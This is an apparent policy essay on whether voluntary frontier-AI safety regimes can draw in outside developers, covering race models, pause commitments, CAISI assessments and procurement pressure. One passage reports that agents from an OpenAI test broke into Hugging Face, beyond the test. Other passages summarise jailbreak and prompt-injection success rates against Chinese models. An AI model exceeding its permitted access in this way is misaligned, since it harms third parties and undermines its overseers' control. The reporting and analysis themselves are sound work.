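King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's work. In his book on the institute, Joseph Rees judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and because regulation limited competition between them, a company lost little business by being careful. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the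 closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a company, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator stands behind the September accord's auditors.

The World Trade Organization keeps its members by offering them something they would lose by leaving. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before they took effect. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the United States never considered leaving because members can deny low trade barriers to non-members. For an AI scheme, the equivalent would be contracts, insurance or legal protection that only members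 could get.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has nearly every country as a member and restricts trade with non-members. But Barrett (1998) points out that it had an easier task than most treaties, because the benefits of banning the chemicals were so large that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. Similarly, an AI safety measure that a developer would want even if no other developer adopted it, such as better protection against the theft of its own model, would need little help from a pledge.

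Andrew King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use pressure from governments or campaigning groups to discipline members, have impartial and often third-party checks, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care moved in this direction. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

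### Principled reasons to refuse

Some developers would have reasons to stay out even if joining were free. One is legal uncertainty, which Meta cited when it refused the European code. Companies may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In February 2026, ten American state attorneys general, led by Florida's, warned roughly 80 companies that taking part in voluntary schemes such as the US Plastics Pact might expose them to antitrust liability, according to Mondaq's *Collective Action or Collusion*. The month before, the Federal Trade Commission had sent similar warnings to 42 law firms about a diversity certificate. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably ask whether a joint promise to delay risky models would attract the same attention. This is less of a concern for a testing agreement between one company and a government office, since it involves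 no deal with a competitor.

Developers also have a legitimate concern about secrecy. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, accept that many details about safety and security should remain confidential. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. These methods reduce the risk of a leak, but the company still has to trust the auditors who see the material.

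A developer may not trust the people who would assess it. An assessor might have worked for a rival or hope to work for one, and a government tester might belong to an agency that also has power over the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. These measures would address a domestic company's concern about conflicts of interest, but would do little to persuade a Chinese developer to open its records to an American agency.

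A company may also decline because it fears the voluntary scheme will become compulsory. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) observes that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards when judging what conduct is reasonable. Its example is the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which is voluntary but has become a common point of reference. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programmes and has an interest in the subject, but the observation is plausible. Staying out offers limited protection, because a court can compare an outsider's conduct with the same standard. The company also gives up a say in what the standard contains. Declining for this reason makes most sense for a company that thinks its refusal could stop the scheme from becoming normal practice.

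The last objection is that the rules favour the companies that wrote them. Lenox reports that some antitrust experts see industry self-regulation as a way for leading firms to force out cheaper rivals, and notes that leading firms may lobby the government to impose their standard on everyone. A fixed audit fee favours large firms even if nobody intends it to. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, even the lightest audit would cost a firm with $10 million in annual revenue 3% to 6% of that revenue, compared with less than 0.01% for a firm with $10 billion.

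A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a basic audit, so the fee is a poor excuse for a frontier developer to decline. It is a better one for a small company that adapts someone else's model, if the scheme covers such companies. The rules can still favour incumbents in other ways, for instance by requiring a large compliance department or tests that the scheme's founding companies already run. A newcomer that declines for these reasons can make its case more credible by publishing other evidence of safety or hiring its own assessor.

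## What does one outsider do to the companies that take part?

A company that waits for an auditor releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. Some customers will not wait, and researchers who want to work on the most capable model may leave too. In the ten-developer example, each of the four participants had a net gain of only 2, so an outsider that took business worth more than 2 from each of them would end the scheme.

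The evidence on staff points partly the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but suspects some candidates cite the practice only to show that they would fit in. Investors have not obviously punished restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a training delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This reflects only one morning's trading, and the announcement also covered other things.

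Participants may also cut their own precautions to keep up with the outsider. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that automation.

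Finally, when an outsider causes an accident, careful companies and the public share the damage. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI belongs to most voluntary regimes, but an outsider's agents could have done the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called the economic damage from the break-in minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

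### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far competitors would cut precautions to keep up with one another. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

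Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is low.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All choose the same safety level, *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to that team than a rival's win. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety therefore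 falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

Information makes matters worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which μ is 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

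*Chance that the race ends in disaster.*

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead is dangerous.

There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

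In the model, each team sets its own safety level, so teams are not divided into participants and outsiders. An outsider can be added by requiring one team to keep to total safety and letting the other choose. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, with μ and enmity both equal to 1. If both must keep to total safety, there is no risk. If only one must, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster is about 12%. If neither must, both drop to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from the two teams reacting to each other, since the risk would be only about 12% if the participant kept to total safety.

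The participant has a reason to break its promise, since its expected payoff is 0.33 if it keeps the promise and 0.41 if it matches the outsider's 0.82. But the outsider would then cut further, and once both teams settle at 0.5, each gets only 0.25. The participant would therefore do better with a promise it could not revoke.

These numbers are illustrations and do not estimate the real risk. Armstrong and colleagues point out that their model gives all teams the same enmity, allows no partial knowledge of capabilities, and goes straight to the equilibrium without tracing how the teams reach it. The model also has one winner and no regulator, and it assumes that safety work always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work improves the product, for instance by making an AI system follow instructions more reliably, and a company would do that work even in a race.

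### Commitments with penalties

The Anh Han and colleagues study a similar race with evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whatever strategy has been working best. Developers can take precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and move faster at the risk of causing a disaster. If disaster is likely enough, taking precautions spreads without any rule requiring it. If disaster is very unlikely, skipping precautions is better for society too, since the benefits arrive sooner. Between those extremes, skipping precautions spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers took them.

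In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira compare two kinds of penalty. The first punishes all risk-taking, which helps when the risk is moderate but does harm when it is low, because it suppresses useful innovation. The second lets developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and punishes only those that sign and then break it. In a short race, the second produced good outcomes at every level of risk they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty.

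Such penalties close the compliance gap. Without them, a developer can sign, skip the precautions and keep its speed. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such penalties. Penalties also don't affect a developer that never signs, except by excluding it from the agreement. The 2022 result depends on someone being able to detect a broken promise, and its model doesn't include national borders or published model weights.

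### Policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has really changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

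The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help from another. This is right for some kinds of misuse, since a person who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will give them. The reasoning is much less convincing for accidents, because a rival's poorly controlled agents don't make OpenAI's own agents safer.

The clause also lets the least careful developer influence other developers' standards. Being more protective than that developer may be a low bar, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. If several companies adopted similar clauses, each could cite another's adjustment to justify its own. The requirement to announce any change helps limit this because it gives critics something to examine.

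In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

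In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley illustrates this reasoning with numbers. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe this about itself. If they all continue for the sake of safety, they end up in the race they all say they want to avoid.

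The campaign website *Do not accept* lists the revision among broken safety commitments and accuses companies of justifying recklessness by pointing to others. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, according to which four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. As a counterexample, it offers the Cold War, when rivals negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. That is a good reply to the claim that competitors can never agree, but governments agreed to those limits together, so the example doesn't show that one company should have stopped by itself.

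Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest in institutional design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but a policy that a company can rewrite when a rival moves ahead is plainly weaker than one that needs someone else's consent to change.

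### How much did Anthropic's delay slow things down?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment work, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

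The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, took the figure from the group's simulation of how AI speeds up its own development, and thinks it is a slight underestimate. The simulation projects when AI will reach milestones such as matching the best human AI researchers, and users can add a policy to see how far the dates move. The inputs are very uncertain, so the results form a wide distribution.

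The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic stopped only the pretraining run. Its researchers can spend the six weeks using their existing models to improve their methods, so the new model presumably starts training late but benefits from those improvements.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more, provided the company keeps it up, because the wait recurs with every new model. The project's estimates for the three measures are as follows:

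| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally | – |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with superintelligence as the milestone. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies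 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

The pause has value beyond a few days' delay. The simulation measures only the delay, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the company used them to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause would help even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have without it. The estimate also leaves out anything rivals might do in response.

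One LessWrong reader asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a blatant deception. The outside evaluators could give a better answer by checking how the company used its computers during those weeks. By Amodei's account, they now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

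### Can a leader draw the others in?

Amodei argues that a leading company should show restraint because others copy it. Researchers can adopt published safety methods, recruits and customers reward good practice, and legislators can see that a measure is workable before they require it. He calls this a "race to the top". His essay of 30 November pairs the steps Anthropic has taken with five principles for legislation, including waiting periods and embedded evaluators.

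Amodei admits that in a race to the top, a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example therefore leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a poor trade if even the best current practice is inadequate. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

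Events in autumn 2026 partly support his view. Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Anthropic committed only itself to embedded evaluators, but the White House accord later that month called for some form of outside assessment of all signatories, including Nvidia. The idea became considerably weaker as it spread, because an auditor who is chosen by a company and reports to its board is a much weaker check than an evaluator with an employee's access.

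OpenAI's actions are harder to attribute to Anthropic's delay. On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, to its real competitive disadvantage.

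Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for "loss", the logarithm of perplexity, on internal code that the company kept out of training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

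Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. He noted that each developer tests on its own code, so the two scales are not comparable. A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

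In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple version of the limit would be good but weaker than other options, partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

The exchange is some evidence that rivals respond to one another, since both companies published figures they had kept private. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability usually makes things worse, because a leader with a narrow margin cuts its precautions. But companies need such figures to agree on a limit, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust. Whether publication helps therefore depends on whether an agreement follows. Kaplan also raised the idea of evaluators inside the companies to check compliance. Altman and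 Brockman's essay names no outside verifier.

Such a limit would bind only the developers that accepted it. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He thinks it would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If the American companies slowed down without one, they could lose their lead before the safety work was finished.

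## Can a model be assessed without its developer's consent?

DeepSeek has joined none of the main voluntary regimes, yet CAISI has published two assessments of its models. CAISI didn't need an agreement because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights. Without the developer's consent, an assessor can learn less about a model the company only sells access to, and almost nothing about one it keeps to itself.

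Without the developer's help, an assessor has four sources of evidence:

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A public service that anyone can query | How the current product answers, and how easily users can get round its filters | What the model could do without the filters; whether the company will change it tomorrow |
| Downloaded weights | Much of what the model can do, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards | How the developer's own hosted service behaves; how the company trained the model |
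| Published documents | What the company claims, and which subjects it avoids | Whether the claims are true |
| Staff and business customers | Decisions and incidents that the company has not announced | Whether the account is complete; anything the person never saw or may not disclose |

Tests of a public service can show that a dangerous capability exists, but not that it is absent. If a chatbot fails to produce a working cyberattack, the model may lack the skill or a filter may have stopped it. Downloading the model's weights removes much of this doubt, because the tester controls the filters and can run the model for as long as the budget allows. Even then, the tester depends on instructions from the developer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt published by its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu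 AI).

A company's documents are most useful for checking its claims against tests. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer had seen. Z.ai reported no benchmark results on cyberattacks, safeguards or the security of AI agents, so a reader of its documents would have learned nothing about the main dangers.

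Only staff can describe what happens inside the company. They may risk their jobs or break a confidentiality agreement by doing so, and an outsider usually cannot check their account without the company's records.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the widest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cyber tasks. The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow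 malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

Five more assessments followed in the next year:

| Model and developer | Published | Ability compared with American models | Another finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | 40% on Cybench, a hacking test; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
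| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | May 2026 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Never refused a request to develop an exploit in 10 test tasks |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, on average; the best American models averaged 28.5 | Completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
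| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | September 2026 | – | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The Kimi K2 figures come from CAISI, which also found that the model slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%). The Kimi K3 figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

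The two institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published the weights. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted. They do not explain the hosting arrangement or say whether Moonshot helped, so this may not be a case of testing without consent. The assessment had the best timing of the six, since the report appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment came out a month after the model, when nobody could have recalled the copies.

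CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai's service. It reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

### How CAISI arrives at "eight months behind"

CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks in five subjects to estimate the ability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

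CAISI scores ability in points, and every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's single figure for the lag combines very uneven results. On one set of problems from a university-run mathematics competition, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The figure therefore depends on which subjects are included and on the equal weight CAISI gives to each. CAISI also partly estimated V4 Pro's score on the only cyber benchmark, extrapolating from a subset of the tasks.

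On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind. CAISI's result is more credible because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of the nine were not public. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look better than it is. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarise CAISI's result as a widening gap.

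Scores also depend on the test set-up. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. The same model scored 24% on that benchmark in CAISI's joint report with the British institute, published the same month. This difference does not change the ranking, but it is a reason not to read much into a lead of two or three points.

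### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That is a fair complaint about the presentation, but it does not refute the main security findings, which concern how easily attackers can manipulate the models and do not depend on any hidden code from DeepSeek.

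CAISI has a conflict of interest because its mandate gives it a reason to judge foreign models harshly. The office has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks both evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

Still, it has published results that don't suit the mandate. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek was usually cheaper. It also found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

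Other testers have reached similar conclusions. UK AISI judged GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. Like CAISI, it put the model level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an openly available model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report getting past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models deserves some caution. But anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and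 repeat the tests, which outsiders cannot do with a confidential audit.

### What a consenting developer adds

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for three closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions unavailable to the public, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so it could measure close to each model's full capability. If an American company with a closed model refused to cooperate, CAISI would have to test the public product and guess how much the safeguards lowered its scores.

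If a developer declines to take part but has released its model's weights, the model is in some ways easier to examine than one covered by a testing agreement. The tester has the entire model and can retrain it or inspect its internals without permission. But even the lightest of the AI Assurance Levels includes written statements from the developer and some internal company information, and an uninvited tester has neither.

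The biggest gap in an assessment made without the company's consent is any model the company has not released. Z.ai may have a more capable successor in internal use, and no test of GLM-5.3 would reveal it. Tests also cannot show how well a company protects its unreleased weights, whether it has tested for biological risks, or who can overrule its safety staff. To learn these things, an assessor needs either the company's consent or a legal power to demand the information, such as the EU's AI Office has.

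Results also go out of date. A company can tighten or loosen the filters on a hosted service without telling the people who tested it. Downloaded weights change only when users modify them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact and warned that people who run the model themselves can remove those refusals, so misuse may be easier than the safeguard results suggest. Those results also don't describe Z.ai's own service, which may have extra filters.

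Finally, a provider's terms of service may forbid the tests. Such terms commonly prohibit attempts to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the product, and a safety tester may need to do both. The provider can close the tester's account, and the threat of a lawsuit alone may deter a university or a small non-profit. A government office is harder to intimidate, but the provider can still close its account.

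### Ratings that include companies whether or not they cooperate

Some organisations rate the developer instead of the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards up to 100 points for what a company discloses about its data, computing power, testing and products. A company earns no points for information it does not make public.

The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers using only public information, and they averaged 37. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked 19 developers to submit reports, and the 14 that agreed averaged 58. Those developers disclosed facts they had never published, which is the clearest evidence that a rating can change what companies do. But the five that declined did not appear in the results. In December 2025 the researchers again scored companies that submitted nothing,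 gathering the evidence themselves. The average fell to about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. The researchers had also made the criteria stricter, so the fall does not measure how much the industry's openness declined.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies from public evidence and a questionnaire. A company that ignores the questionnaire still gets a grade. In the 2025 editions, answering it counted towards the mark for information sharing, and a company that did not answer also lost the chance to describe unpublished work. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and none received higher than a C+.

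It is hard to find a company that became safer because of its grade. Developers published new safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies in 2025, but the Seoul deadline and new laws may have prompted them. The July 2026 edition recorded weakened promises to pause, which is evidence against the grades making companies safer. These ratings also favour companies that write well about their safety work, because the graders cannot inspect the work itself.

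### The halt to CAISI's public reporting

In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking that CAISI be allowed to publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June that linked the decision to national-security concerns. A week before that article, President Trump had ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

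There are reasonable arguments for keeping findings secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker, and a developer may share more with a government that keeps the information confidential. Budd replied that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI has since partly resumed publication. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared on 17 July (NIST, 2026), followed by assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST's list of the office's publications includes no separate evaluation of an American model since the halt. American models appear in the assessments of Chinese models only as points of comparison. The public can therefore read more of the government's findings about Z.ai, which has no known testing agreement with CAISI, than about Google or xAI, which signed agreements in May.

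If an American company refuses testing, CAISI could still buy access to its product and find serious faults. But if the findings stayed classified, customers, insurers and journalists would not know about them, which would remove one source of pressure on the company.

Publishing an assessment does not guarantee that the developer will respond to it. In July CAISI reported publicly that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits. Four weeks later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a more capable model whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues found easy to bypass. The timing does not show that Z.ai ignored the criticism, since GLM-5.3 was probably almost finished when CAISI reported. But Z.ai was free to release it without answering CAISI's findings, and businesses that wanted a cheap, capable model could still download it.

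## Can government purchasing rules bring outsiders in?

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and they can decline to buy from any developer that refuses an assessment. The developer can still refuse, but it loses the sale and perhaps sales to government contractors too. In the earlier example of ten developers, a members-only benefit brought everyone in once it was worth more than the net cost of joining. A large public contract could be such a benefit.

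Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains why this pressure is unusually strong in the United States. The federal government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules, and decides who may compete for its business. The main frontier developers already supply it and want to sell it more. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, observes that contractors often fight over the government's terms but rarely walk away.

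### How a purchase condition reaches a developer

An agency first writes a requirement into its solicitation, the document that invites bids. It might require an outside safety assessment of any AI model in the product. Bidders explain how they meet the requirement, and the winner certifies that it complies. The winner then passes the obligation to its suppliers through a flow-down clause, a contract term that each supplier must also pass on to its own suppliers.

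If the certification is false, the agency can end the contract. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act and recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The company is liable only if it knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and if the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay.

Suppose a developer sells nothing to any government. A software company pays the developer $200,000 a year for access to its model and builds the model into a tool for searching technical documents. An engineering contractor uses the tool in a $20 million project for a federal agency, which requires an outside assessment of every model involved. The contractor asks the software company for evidence of an assessment, and the software company asks the developer, which has none.

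The developer has no contract with the agency and owes it nothing. But if the contractor knowingly made a false certification and a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the contractor could owe $60 million plus penalties because of a component that accounts for 1% of the contract price. The contractor will therefore probably insist on evidence or a different model.

The developer then has to decide whether an assessment is worth the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is more than this customer pays in a year. If four such customers asked for one, $800,000 a year would be at stake, and the audit would begin to make financial sense. The pressure on a developer therefore depends on how much of its revenue comes through federal contractors and how easily those contractors can switch models.

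The result would be different if the software company had downloaded an open-weight model for free. The contractor could still demand a replacement, but the publisher would lose no fee and would have no contract to add the clause to.

Tillipman reports that contractors already have a strong incentive to put duties such as incident reporting and cooperation with audits into subcontracts, reseller agreements and the terms on which they buy access to models. A model provider can therefore face the government's requirements without signing a government contract.

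### Statute, executive policy and individual contracts

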